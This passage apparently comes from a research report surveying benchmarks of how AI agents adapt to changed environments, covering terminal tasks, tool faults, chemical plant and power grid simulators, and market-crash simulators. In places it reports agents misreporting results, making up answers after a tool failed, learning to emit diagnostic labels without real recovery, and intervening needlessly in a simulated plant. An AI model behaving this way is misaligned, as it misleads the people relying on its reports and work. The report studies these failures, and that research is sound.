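Singh and colleagues' table only partly supports their conclusion that strong performance on base tasks does not reliably predict adaptation. Across the seven models, the correlation between base and novel scores is 0.92 on Endless Terminals, 0.98 on TB-Lite and 0.97 on Terminal-Bench 2. The better models also retain a larger share of their base score. On Endless Terminals, the top four retain 66% to 83% and the bottom three retain 37% to 49%.

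The base score is a much poorer guide to choosing between models with similar scores, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-2.6, which swap ranks on both Terminal-Bench 2 and Endless Terminals. This comparison matters most to people picking an agent for real work, because they are usually choosing among a few good models. Seven models is also a small sample, and the high correlations are due in large part to the wide gap between the strongest and weakest models.

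Skill predicts how well agents cope with faults less well when the models compared come from the same family. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) covers 1,350 runs of agents whose tools returned errors, wrong values or nothing at all. The larger of two gpt-oss models did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. Sah and colleagues tested two Llama models on payment and database tasks. On the tasks that both could do, the smaller model recovered 54.2% of the time and the larger 44.5%, though the margin of error included no difference or a modest advantage for the larger model.

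### Where the agents go wrong

To find out where the agents failed, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs on changed Endless Terminals tasks. GPT-5.5 recognised that something was wrong in 80.6% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. But GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and got past it in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Grok-4.20 also repeated a failed approach, or a superficial variant of one, in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

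In one run, GPT-5.4-mini searched the log files and got counts of zero. It found the zeros odd, looked at the raw bytes, decoded the text and passed. GPT-5.5, the stronger model, also noticed the suspicious zeros in one of its runs, but it repeated the same kind of search and wrongly reported that the logs contained none of the words it was searching for.

Every model succeeded more often when it found the cause. GPT-OSS-120B passed 64% of the time when it changed its approach after a diagnosis, compared with 22% when it changed its approach without one. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, since a change that is easy to diagnose may also be easy to work around.

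This seems to conflict with SAIL-ON, where Holder and colleagues found that characterising a novelty did little to help agents adapt. The difference may be due to how the tests select changes. AGNI is designed to exclude cases in which an agent can cope without noticing the change, so the agent has to respond, and knowing the cause helps.

The labels need some caution. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted false facts in customer-service tasks, such as a message confirming a flight change that had never gone through. Its automated analysis could tell whether an agent had relied on the false fact, but could not reliably tell when it first did so. The timing matters because it shows which mistake the agent made. In 44 runs the agent relied on the false fact and also saw evidence against it at some point, but in 27 of them the evidence arrived only after the agent had first used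 the fact. Those agents had failed to check the fact, rather than ignored evidence against it. AGNI's labels do separate seeing the evidence from recognising it, but they depend on a language model to place each step correctly.

### Training on changed environments

If agents fail because they have only seen environments that work as expected, training them on changed ones should help. Singh and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. Each training set had 8,000 tasks, none of which appeared in the evaluation. The scores are percentages on Endless Terminals.

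| Training | Base | Novel | Share of base score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9 | 11.1 | 20% |
| Half ordinary, half changed, from different tasks | 56.2 | 27.6 | 49% |
| Half ordinary, half changed, from the same tasks | 59.8 | 29.5 | 49% |
| As above, and the model states the purpose of each action | 64.3 | 37.9 | 59% |

Ordinary training improved the model on the base tasks but widened the adaptation gap from 29.2 to 45.8 points. Replacing half of the training tasks with changed ones more than doubled the novel score and barely lowered the base score. In the bottom row, the model also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, which raised both scores.

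Rewarding the labels directly worked less well. One scheme rewarded the model for trying new fixes after it had labelled a step as diagnosis or revision. The share of failures followed by such a label rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but the share of commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on novel tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. The model had learned to produce the labels without recovering from failures more often.

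The main result calls for caution for two reasons. First, AGNI generated the changes in both the training set and the test, so the model may have partly learned the kinds of change GPT-5.5 tends to invent. Testing on hidden changes written by a separate team would have checked for this. Gains on TB-Lite, whose base tasks come from another source, were also tiny in absolute terms, with the novel score rising from 2.7% to at most 5.0%. Second, a better training method can achieve similar results with ordinary tasks. ECHO, which also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print, reached 26.3% on the novel tasks without any changed environments in training, close to the 27.6% in the table.

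### Why the gap is not a failure rate

An adaptation gap of 30 points does not mean that an agent will fail 30% more often at work. The gap describes what happens once a relevant change has occurred, and AGNI provides no estimate of how often that is. Suppose that one job in a hundred meets a change like those in the Endless Terminals set. With the average scores of the seven models, overall success would be

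0.99 × 84.1% + 0.01 × 53.4% = 83.8%

which is only 0.3 points below the base score. If one job in five met such a change, the loss would be about six points.

The selection of tasks also both widens and narrows the gap. AGNI removes the hardest changes, which GPT-5.5 never overcomes in eight attempts, and the harmless ones, which leave the old solution working. Singh and colleagues then chose evaluation pairs that span a range of difficulty and plausibility, as rated by GPT-5.5. This mix is useful for telling models apart, but it should not be expected to match the changes agents meet in practice.

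GPT-5.5's own score is especially hard to interpret. The changes target assumptions it made, which should lower its score. But it also had to recover from every change at least once during construction, a requirement no other model had to meet, and this should raise its score. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Rerunning the pipeline with a different model in GPT-5.5's role would show how much the ranking depends on the choice of model, but Singh and colleagues do not report such a run.

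They acknowledge most of these limits. They describe their tests as simple and curated, and don't claim to have measured adaptation to several changes at once, to very long tasks or to open-ended deployment.

### Simpler designs

An evaluator can avoid many of these complications by making tools fail at random. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a planning benchmark in which the agent fills the gaps in a grid, such as a weekly course timetable, subject to limits on cost, credits and so on. Yang, Song and colleagues tested one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on the timetable tasks, rejecting each tool call with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Performance fell noticeably at 0.1 and further at 0.3, most of all on tasks with many gaps or many misleading options. They plot the scores for each setting but give no overall figure for the drop.

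This design is cheap and easy to repeat, and it doesn't rely on a model to judge what counts as a good test. But the right response to a random rejection is nearly always to try again. If 30% of calls fail independently, a call will fail three times in a row only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The model took an average of 156 steps per task across the benchmark, so at a failure rate of 10% it would meet about 16 rejections per task if each step made one call. The test therefore measures whether an agent can keep track of its task through many small interruptions. The agent never has to give up its plan, whereas it does when a text search stops working on its files.

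Another option is to train a model on one set of tools and then alter the tools. Lv, Wu and colleagues (July 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 examples of looking up places and doing calculations, then changed the tools' names, feedback and logic only in the test. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the unchanged test. "Ordinary training" means supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy successful runs.

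| Change to the tools | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar tool's description now forbids its use | −29.8 | −50.4 | −4.1 |
| A tool replies that it is obsolete and names a replacement | −8.5 | −45.3 | −5.3 |
| The tools must run in the reverse order | −8.5 | −28.0 | −9.8 |

Ordinary training seems to have created much of the weakness, although part of the contrast with the untrained model may only reflect that the untrained model had less accuracy to lose. The trained model often carried on as though the obsolete tool had worked, which fits the idea that training was responsible. A version trained by reinforcement learning followed the redirection and generally handled altered names better, but it also did badly when the order of the tools was reversed.

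In a fourth test, a necessary tool failed permanently, and the correct response was to say that the task was impossible. The model did this 12.2% of the time before training and 0.2% after ordinary training. The version trained by reinforcement learning often acknowledged the error but then made up an answer.

Training with disturbances raised the refusal rate to 99.6%, but the added examples included redirected tools and permanent failures, the same kinds of event as in two of the tests. When Lv and colleagues added only the permanent failures, the refusal rate was 99.2%, but accuracy still fell by 36.5 points when a tool named its replacement. Adding only the unexpected feedback fixed the redirection problem but left the refusal rate at 1.7%. The model had learned to handle particular disturbances and showed little sign of a general ability to adapt. These results make it more pressing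 to ask whether AGNI's training taught a general ability, since its training and test changes also came from a common source.

### Fault-injection benchmarks of late 2026

Kaynar and colleagues (November 2026) broke tools in nine ways on a real file system with real databases. Their four agents recovered correctly in 18.9% to 67.6% of runs. Whether an agent made something up depended more on the type of fault than on the model. When a tool returned only part of the data, agents gave a confident wrong answer in 38.3% of runs. When the system denied them permission, they did so in 15.3% of runs and honestly reported the failure in most of the others. Missing data is harder to notice than a denial because a partial table can look complete. The agents were two Llama models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest current models may do better.

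*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026), also published in November, did test newer models. The agents had to file an issue and write a report in a private installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, while Gupta injected rate limits, server errors and lost replies. Software around the agent handled some of the retries. Each model had 96 runs, of which 84 could be completed. Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 84, and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 83, with the outcome of one run unknown. The much older GPT-4o mini completed 67.

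Newer models therefore appear to handle this kind of fault very well, at least when the task is simple. Gupta's prompt supplied the exact text of the issue and the report, so the agent only had to carry out the steps. GPT-6.1 Sol was less reliable in an earlier experiment with harder bursts of server errors, where a message listing its unfinished steps lowered its success rate by 7.9 points compared with a neutral invitation to take another turn.

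Gupta also chose faults from a fixed catalogue rather than targeting assumptions the models had made in earlier runs. GPT-5.5 did best overall in the AGNI tests but still lost 9 to 23 points when the changes targeted its assumptions. A perfect score on handling rate limits and lost replies is weak evidence that Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol would avoid a similar loss.

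## The case for detailed plant simulators with failing equipment

When a pump fails in a chemical plant, liquid builds up on one side and runs out on the other. Temperatures and pressures shift, and automatic controllers respond, sometimes making the problem worse. Process engineers therefore want the consequences of a simulated failure to follow from the plant's mass, energy and pressure balances. If an evaluator writes the consequences by hand, the test covers only the ones they thought of. The case for market simulators rests on a similar argument about prices.

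Process engineers also want the agent to have the same controls as a human operator. An operator can start a spare pump or lower a temperature setpoint, but can't unblock a valve with a command or switch off the safety system. With fewer controls, an agent might fail because it had no way to respond to the fault. If it could cancel the fault directly, it would pass the test without having to work out a response.

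### The Tennessee Eastman process

The older standard is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. Its reactor, condenser, separator, compressor and stripper (a column that purifies the product) form a loop, so a problem in one unit soon affects the others. The plant is unstable without control. Researchers test their methods by switching on numbered disturbances, such as the loss of a feed or a sticking cooling valve.

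Much of this research is about detecting and diagnosing faults. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026), for example, language models diagnose Tennessee Eastman runs by choosing between normal operation and five faults listed in the prompt. A model could diagnose every run correctly without showing how it would respond to a sticking valve.

A correct diagnosis can still lead to a bad action. In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that recognises a loss of cooling in a reactor but then relies on a suspect flow measurement, breaks a procedure or acts too late. A model that can't identify the fault may still respond well by holding steady or calling an operator. The benchmark therefore scores the diagnosis and the action separately.

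In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) put language models in charge of a revised Tennessee Eastman plant for 48 simulated hours at a time. The models could change the basic controllers' targets, switch on ready-made control loops, cut production or shut the plant down. Each supervisor had 39 runs, including 15 in which the plant would have settled without intervention.

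| Supervisor | Forced shutdowns | Correct final diagnosis | Unnecessary interventions (of 15) | Mean production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control only | 15 | – | 0 | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 | – | 0 | 1,123 |
| Nine alarm rules | 0 | 7.7% | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 0 | 66.7% | 9 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 1 | 69.2% | 7 | 987 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 64.1% | 12 | 1,058 |
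| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 38.5% | 12 | 1,001 |

The nine alarm rules almost never identified the right cause, yet they prevented every shutdown. In a separate test, switching on one set of ready-made loops kept the plant running under every type of disturbance, which suggests that the rules did not need to identify the cause to prevent a shutdown. The SAIL-ON agents' ability to cope with a change also did not depend on identifying it.

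Counting only shutdowns would also hide the models' main weakness, which was intervening unnecessarily. They intervened in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no intervention. In one of these, GLM-5.2 caused a shutdown by making five changes that each looked acceptable on a six-hour forecast but together drained the stripper. Full conventional control, a 1996 design tuned for this plant, never intervened unnecessarily and produced more than any of the models.

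### Power grids with an opponent

Similar tests for electricity grids appeared several years earlier. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition in which agents ran a simulated grid for a week in five-minute steps. An agent could reroute power cheaply by reconfiguring substations, or pay more to change how much the power stations generated.

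In one track, an automated opponent disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. A physical simulator then recalculated the flow on every other line. Any line that stayed overloaded for too long also disconnected, which could start a chain of failures ending in a blackout.

An agent scored 0 if it did no better than one that never acted, and 80 if it got through the week. It could earn up to 20 more points by cutting costs. The winning team, from the technology company Baidu, averaged 59.3 over 24 test weeks, and the runner-up averaged 46.9. There were nine weeks that no agent completed, most of them in winter, when demand is highest.

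The teams knew that lines would fail and could train on such failures, but they did not know which line would fail or when. In this report's terms, the failures were edge cases, not novelties. Training on them may still have had wider benefits. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) compares leading agents from this competition with one from an earlier competition that had no opponent. The agents that had faced an opponent did better in both competitions, but different teams had built the agents, so other differences could explain the result.

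*Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), written by the next competition's organisers, describes what makes a good opponent. The opponent should be unpredictable, so that agents can't learn its attack patterns, and equally difficult for every participant. It also shouldn't be so aggressive that the contest has little relation to running a grid, so it attacked only one power line at a time.

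### The OperAItor plant

The OperAItor benchmark, published in November 2026, models both physical consequences and an operator's controls in more detail. In its acetone plant, a heated reactor produces acetone and hydrogen, and a distillation column separates the acetone from leftover isopropyl alcohol. Of the model's 113 variables, 41 describe quantities that build up or run down over time, such as the liquid in each vessel, and the other 72 are calculated from these at each instant.

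Eight automatic controllers keep temperatures, pressures and liquid levels near their targets. The agent can change these targets, alter the feed rate, start a standby pump, use auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. Eleven safety functions operate independently of the agent, which can't override them. They use the true state of the simulated plant even when a sensor is wrong, and six of them stop the plant.

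Vyas and Mercangöz keep a command separate from its effect. If a fault has restricted the hydrogen vent to 20% of its range, the vent will open only 20%, even if the controller and the safety system both order it fully open. An agent therefore can't recover just by issuing the right command to broken equipment.

The 20 scenarios use ten faults, alone or in combinations of two or three. The faults include failed pumps, a leaking drum, a heater stuck on high and a pressure sensor that reads too low. In the scenarios that would stop an unattended plant, each fault lasts at least ten minutes past the point when that plant would have stopped. The agent has to keep the plant running until the fault ends.

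### From lost cooling to shutdown

In the distillation column, acetone-rich vapour rises to the top, where a water-cooled condenser turns it into liquid. The liquid collects in a drum. Some of it leaves as product, and the rest, called reflux, flows back down the column to improve the separation. When the condenser loses most of its cooling, four equations determine what happens:

Q = UA × u × η × (T − T_w)

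F = the smaller of Q/λ and V + k(P − 1)

rate of change of P = (V − F)/C

rate of change of M = F − (R + D + leak)

Q is the heat the condenser can remove, which depends on its size and heat transfer (UA), how far the water valve is open (u), its effectiveness (η) and the temperature difference between the top of the column (T) and the water (T_w). Vapour arrives at rate V and condenses at rate F, giving up heat λ per unit. P is the pressure in bar, M is the liquid in the drum, R is the reflux and D is the product withdrawn. The constants k and C set how strongly pressure and condensation affect each other.

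1. **Cooling falls.** The fault cuts η to 0.2. The pressure controller responds by opening the water valve, which is normally about 60% open. Even fully open, the valve can raise the flow by only two thirds, so if η is normally 1 and the temperatures have not yet changed, the condenser can remove about a third of its usual heat (0.2/0.6).
2. **Less vapour condenses.** Normally about 153 kilomoles (kmol) an hour condense, enough to supply 80 of reflux and 73 of product. If the condenser was working at its available capacity, a third of this is about 51.
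3. **Pressure rises.** More vapour now arrives than condenses, so V − F is positive.
4. **The drum empties.** The level controller can cut the product flow to zero, but the usual reflux alone takes 80 kmol an hour out of a drum that receives about 51. A hotter column top also makes the temperature controller ask for more reflux, which would empty the drum faster.
5. **The plant stops.** At 10.59 kmol of liquid, a safety function shuts off the feed, the reactor's heating and outlet, the reflux, the product flow and the column's steam.

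The figures in steps 1, 2 and 4 are rough estimates from the published equations and normal flows. In the simulation, the shutdown comes 13.2 minutes after the fault. Vyas and Mercangöz mention that lost cooling can trip the high-pressure limit, but in this scenario the drum runs low first. An evaluator writing the consequences by hand could easily have chosen the high-pressure shutdown instead.

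### What the agents achieved

Without an agent, the plant stops in 18 of the 20 scenarios. Vyas and Mercangöz can check each of the agent's commands in several ways before it reaches the plant. One is a judge, which is a second call to the agent's language model. Another is a digital twin, a copy of the simulated plant that predicts the next 30 minutes. A third is a set of fixed checks, from the same framework as ADMITBench, that test whether the agent has cited real evidence, identified the hazard, followed procedure and stayed within its authority. A fourth combines the fixed checks with a 30-minute prediction.

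The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop in the main set of runs.

| Model | No check | Judge | Digital twin | Fixed checks | Fixed checks and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

With any of the checks, agents built on the first three models had 5 to 8 stops, which is how they recovered 52% to 66% of the $399,000 loss. With no check, the same models had only 7 stops each and recovered 58% to 59%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having an agent rather than from checking its commands. With one run per scenario, differences of one or two stops could easily be chance.

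The checks mattered much more for Llama 3.2 3B. When a single pump failed, the agent did nothing without checks, but with the fixed checks it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. Besides filtering proposals, the fixed checks required the agent to fill in a structured record and told it what was wrong with a rejected proposal. This guidance may explain much of the gain, since filtering alone can't produce an action the agent never proposed. The judge did not provide this structure, and using the judge raised the number of stops from 13 to 15.

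Most of the checks also helped when an agent had more chances to do harm. In an earlier set of runs, GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes throughout a fault. It had nine stops without a check, 11 with the judge, five with the digital twin, five with the fixed checks, and six with the fixed checks and prediction.

One of those runs shows the value of a mass balance. The drum was leaking, and the unchecked agent lowered the target for the drum's liquid level. The level controller then withdrew more liquid, and the plant stopped at about 23 minutes, when it would have lasted until about 46 with no agent. When the digital twin checked the agent, it instead reduced the feed and accepted a higher temperature at the top of the column, which reduced the need for reflux and kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

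Giving the models more information did not reliably prevent such mistakes. Vyas and Mercangöz reran six failed scenarios with extra material, such as an operating manual and descriptions of the control loops. In several trials, both GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini kept trying to increase reflux while the drum was draining.

Vyas and Mercangöz compare their agents with a plant that has no agent, but not with simple rules. This is a significant gap, given how well nine rules did in Alhazmi's tests. In eight of the 18 stops, a pump failed while a spare was working, and there was no leak or loss of cooling. A rule that starts the spare whenever a pump fails would probably prevent several of these eight stops.

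Whether an agent outperforms conventional control can also depend on the task. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash set the targets for a simulated distillation column. The agent's error was about a third of a standard predictive controller's when the column started far from its usual conditions and had to reach its target, but about ten times the controller's when the feed changed suddenly. Rosenthal did not simulate equipment failures, but these results suggest that success at reaching new targets is poor evidence of how an agent will cope with a disturbance.

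### Scenarios that no single action can save

Recovery may be impossible for any agent in the four scenarios with lost condenser cooling. Vyas and Mercangöz tried starting spare pumps, changing the feed rate, releasing gas, applying emergency cooling and changing the column's temperature targets, but none of these actions worked on its own. This does not prove that recovery is impossible, because an agent can combine up to three commands in one plan.

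If these four stops are unavoidable, the ordinary score understates how well the agents did. The best agent in the main runs prevented 13 of the 18 stops, or 72%. If the four condenser scenarios were among its five remaining stops, it prevented 13 of the 14 preventable stops, or 93%. Leaving out the four $20,000 stop charges, which make up $80,000 of the loss, also raises the recovered share from 52–66% to about 66–83%.

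Evaluators can avoid this uncertainty by including only failures that some known method survives. Alhazmi did this for the scenarios that shut the plant down under basic control, since full conventional control survived all of them. In the grid competition, by contrast, nobody knows whether a better agent could have completed the nine unfinished weeks. Marot and colleagues note that the number of possible actions makes the best response almost impossible to identify.

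Removing every hopeless scenario has a drawback, because a good operator also needs to know when to stop trying. If the condenser can't be saved, an orderly shutdown may be better than waiting for the safety system to force one. OperAItor has no shutdown command, and its score drops by the same $20,000 for every stop, so an agent gets no credit for recognising that the plant is lost. Alhazmi's plant has one, and an orderly shutdown counts as safe but not as continued operation. No run ended in an orderly shutdown, so the option remains untested.

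### Small models, known faults and a perfect twin

The four language models in OperAItor's main runs were small and much less capable than the best available in late 2026. Alhazmi tested more capable models, which rarely let the plant shut down. But that plant and its controls differed from OperAItor's, so the results do not show how those models would score on OperAItor.

The faults were also familiar to the system. OperAItor's diagnosis step chooses from a catalogue of named faults, and a separate database links known faults to their symptoms and possible remedies. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that conventional methods already respond dependably to faults that engineers anticipated. They hope language models will help with the harder problem of faults that have no prepared response. OperAItor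 mostly tests anticipated faults. A simple way to test the harder problem would be to delete a fault from the catalogue and the database before injecting it.

The plant is hypothetical. Industrial plants usually make acetone from gaseous isopropyl alcohol at much higher temperatures, but Vyas and Mercangöz altered the chemistry so that the reaction could take place in a liquid. They also chose the safety limits and prices themselves. Their software tests check that the simulator conserves material and that its faults have the intended effects, but can't show that it matches a real plant.

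The simulation also simplifies time by pausing the plant while the agent thinks. With the digital twin, GPT-5 nano averaged about two minutes per decision on the hardware used, and Mistral 7B averaged nearly seven. A failed reflux pump stops the unattended plant in 6.9 minutes, so Mistral 7B would probably have acted too late if the simulation had not paused.

The digital twin also had an unrealistic advantage. A digital twin is usually a model that exchanges data with a physical plant, but this one is an exact copy of another simulation. It starts from the true state of every vessel, includes the active fault and uses the same equations as the simulated plant. A twin of a real plant would have to estimate the plant's state from imperfect sensors and would get some of the physics wrong, so a command that looks safe in the twin could still shut down the plant.

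### Mismatched models and real equipment

A few researchers have tested what happens when the model is wrong. In a small pilot on four scenarios, Alhazmi replaced a forecast that included the disturbance with one that left it out. The share of time the agent could run the plant without handing over to an operator fell from 100% to 84.5%. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) sets up a larger mismatch for machines that process long sheets of material. Its parameters differ by 8.3% to 50% between the model used for tuning and the "real" system, which is also a simulation.

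Experiments on physical equipment show that even a carefully fitted model can be misleading. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) compares two controllers on a hydraulic rig, one trained on the rig and the other only in simulation. The controller trained on the rig had 12% to 14% less error on three of four test signals and about the same error on the fourth.

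*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that ran the heating network of a research factory. The controller was stable but did much worse than in simulation, even though the simulator had been fitted to real data and was only 5% to 6% off on total energy use over two days. A small error in total energy use therefore did not guarantee similar performance on the real network.

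AI has also controlled equipment in a commercial chemical plant. The control-systems maker Yokogawa (2023) reports that its reinforcement-learning controller operated a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant for almost a year, and that ENEOS then officially adopted it. A later company account, *"A world's first" is now routine*, describes how human operators first entered the values the AI recommended, before the AI controlled the plant directly.

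These trials are better evidence about real equipment than any OperAItor score, but each tested a controller built for one narrow job. Yokogawa's controller, for example, operated two valves. None of the three trials tested a language-model agent or recovery from deliberately injected equipment failures.

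## The case for simulated markets in which shocks spread

Supporters of simulated markets want to test AI agents in a market that reacts both to a shock and to what the agent does about it. A market shock spreads through the decisions of other traders, whereas a failed pump affects the rest of a plant through physical laws that engineers can write into a simulator. After a large forced sale, traders see the price fall and decide whether to buy, sell or wait. Their decisions move the price again, so the same sale may cause a brief dip on one day and a crash on another.

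Most tests of trading strategies replay old prices, a method called backtesting. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) describes how a program steps through historical data and fills the strategy's orders at or near the prices of the day. Those prices barely respond to the orders, so a strategy may learn to exploit conditions that its own orders would have removed, and then do worse with real money.

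A replay also can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) gives the example of an order for a million IBM shares at 10 a.m. on a particular day. If the price rises afterwards, it may have risen for some other reason, and nobody can rerun the real morning without the order to find out. A simulator can run the same morning with and without the order and compare the prices.

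### The order book

An exchange's order book lists the unfilled offers to buy each asset (bids) and to sell it (asks). A trader who names a price places a limit order, which waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order trades immediately at the best available price. The exchange fills the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, usually the oldest.

In an example from Balch and colleagues, the best bids are for 18 shares at $585.33, 18 at $585.32 and 150 at $585.10, and the lowest ask is $585.94. A market order to sell 100 shares fills 18 at $585.33, 18 at $585.32 and 64 at $585.10. The best bid is then $585.10, so the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask falls by 11.5 cents.

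After a sale pushes the price down, the price's next move depends on how other traders respond. Market makers, who earn money by offering both to buy and to sell, may place new bids at the old price or at a lower one. A careful replay of historical orders can reproduce the first drop, because the sale uses up the recorded bids. But the later orders come from a day when the sale never happened, so the replay can't show how traders would have responded to it.

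### Simulated traders

Agent-based simulation replaces the historical orders with simulated traders, each following its own rule. Balch and colleagues used hundreds of "zero intelligence" traders, which place partly random orders based on a noisy estimate of the asset's value. Even these simple traders respond to an unusual order, because it changes the prices they trade at.

The simulated market ran on ABIDES, free software that can connect tens of thousands of simulated traders to an exchange modelled on NASDAQ. OperAItor pauses its chemical plant while the agent chooses an action, but ABIDES adds each trader's computing time to its clock. A slower program therefore sends its orders later, and the price may have moved by then.

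ABIDES also gives every trader a separate stream of random numbers. With a single shared stream, one extra random draw by the tested agent would change every later draw, and the other traders would behave differently for reasons unrelated to the market. With separate streams, researchers can run the same day with and without one order and attribute any difference to the order and the reactions to it. Researchers still use the software, and *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version for training agents.

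The main weakness of an artificial market, which Balch and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody can be sure it is realistic, whereas replayed prices at least come from a real market.

### How a sale grows into a crash in CrashGym

In CrashGym, which Lu and colleagues published in October 2026, the asset is worth 10,000 ticks, a tick being the smallest step in price. An outside account sells 160 to 240 lots with no bad news and no change in the asset's underlying value, so any lasting crash comes from how the market handles the sale. Three mechanisms can make the crash worse.

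The sale has a persistent effect on the price. One market maker posts bids and asks around a central price, and the sale lowers that centre by

shift in ticks = 40 × (lots sold) / (depth of the ten best bids)

where depth is the number of lots on offer. With 40 lots at each price, the ten best bids hold 400, so a sale of 160 lots lowers the centre by 40 × 160/400 = 16 ticks.

The market maker may also withdraw, offering fewer lots at each price as the market becomes more stressed:

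Q = Q̄ × the larger of 0.25 and (1 − β × σ/κ)

Q̄ is the normal depth at each price, β is the strength of the withdrawal and κ is the market's stress scale. The stress σ is the distance the price has fallen since before the sale plus the size of its latest move, both in half-ticks. If the normal depth is 40 lots, the withdrawal strength is 0.5 and the stress equals its scale, the market maker offers 40 × (1 − 0.5 × 1) = 20 lots at each price. The next seller then uses up the bids at each price twice as fast and pushes the price down further, which adds to the stress. In a market where κ is 32, the 16-tick fall above would halve the depth even after the price stopped moving. The depth never drops below a quarter of its normal level, or 10 lots here.

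The third mechanism is forced selling. A trader who buys with borrowed money must keep their own stake above a set share of the position's value. If the stake falls too low, the lender makes a margin call, and the trader has to add cash or sell. Suppose a trader has 104,000 in cash and borrows 1,896,000 to buy 200 lots at 10,000 each. At a price of 9,975, the lots are worth 1,995,000, which leaves a stake of 99,000. If the required share is 5%, the trader needs 99,750, so a price fall of 0.25% is enough to trigger a margin call. CrashGym's trader can't add cash and must sell a fixed fraction of the position, which lowers the price and may trigger another forced sale at the next step.

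Lu and colleagues create different kinds of market by switching withdrawal and forced selling on or off. In all of them, the crash includes a scheduled loss of depth. The market maker offers 400 lots at each price just before the sale and only 24 to 56 when the sale arrives. Only the rest of the loss is a response to stress.

### Choosing between two interventions

The agent plays a policymaker who must act before the crash. It can make the indebted trader sell half the position while the market is calm, which leaves less to sell in a panic. Or it can provide a backstop, a standing bid for 40 lots at the best current price, renewed at every step. Which option works better depends on the market.

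CrashGym calculates the agent's regret from a score for each intervention:

score = −(total shortfall of the price below its pre-crash level) − (trading costs)/100

regret = (score of the better intervention) − (score of the chosen one)

If forced early selling would score −120 and the backstop −132, an agent that chooses the backstop has a regret of 12. An agent that chooses early selling has a regret of zero, even though the market still crashed. Regret also distinguishes large mistakes from small ones, which a count of correct choices can't do. Both interventions face the same random draws, so neither gets an easier market.

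Before choosing, some agents can run up to eight experiments in a laboratory copy of the market, which has the same settings but different random draws. Each experiment shows what one of the interventions does during a crash. The other agents see only a summary of the market in calm conditions and a description of how a crash might spread.

Lu and colleagues drew 24 new markets for their main study and tested each twice, which gave 48 decisions per condition. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed all of its decisions.

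| What Luna had before choosing | Mean regret | Best choices (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| No experiments | 8.878 | 30 |
| Experiments that always returned data from one other market | 6.509 | 33 |
| Experiments in a full copy of the market | 3.785 | 37 |
| Experiments in a simplified copy | 2.660 | 44 |

Experiments in the full copy cut mean regret by 57%. The 95% interval for the absolute reduction runs from 1.028 to 9.507, so the true benefit could be slight or large. Luna did better with the experiments in 13 markets, worse in seven and equally well in four. Under a stricter test, chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about 7.5% of the time.

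It is also unclear how much Luna learned about the particular market. The irrelevant data in the second row showed what a crash looks like in general, and Luna's regret was lower with that data than with none. Relevant experiments lowered regret by a further 2.7 points, with an interval that includes zero.

Comparisons for two other models, Sol and Terra, are incomplete. A technical failure blocked 91 of Sol's 192 decisions, and Terra returned nothing usable in 110. This leaves 20 of the planned 48 pairs for Sol and 16 for Terra. The remaining pairs aren't a random sample, since most of Terra's failures came when it had access to experiments. In an earlier study on markets the researchers had already examined, average regret fell for all four models tested, including from 19.9 to 3.6 for Terra. Lu and colleagues treat that study as exploratory.

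CrashGym tests preparation more than adaptation. The agent learns beforehand how a crash could spread, makes one choice and can't change it once the selling starts. A good score is evidence that the agent can use experiments to make a decision, but not that it would notice an unexpected crash or cope with one.

### When the agents cause the crash

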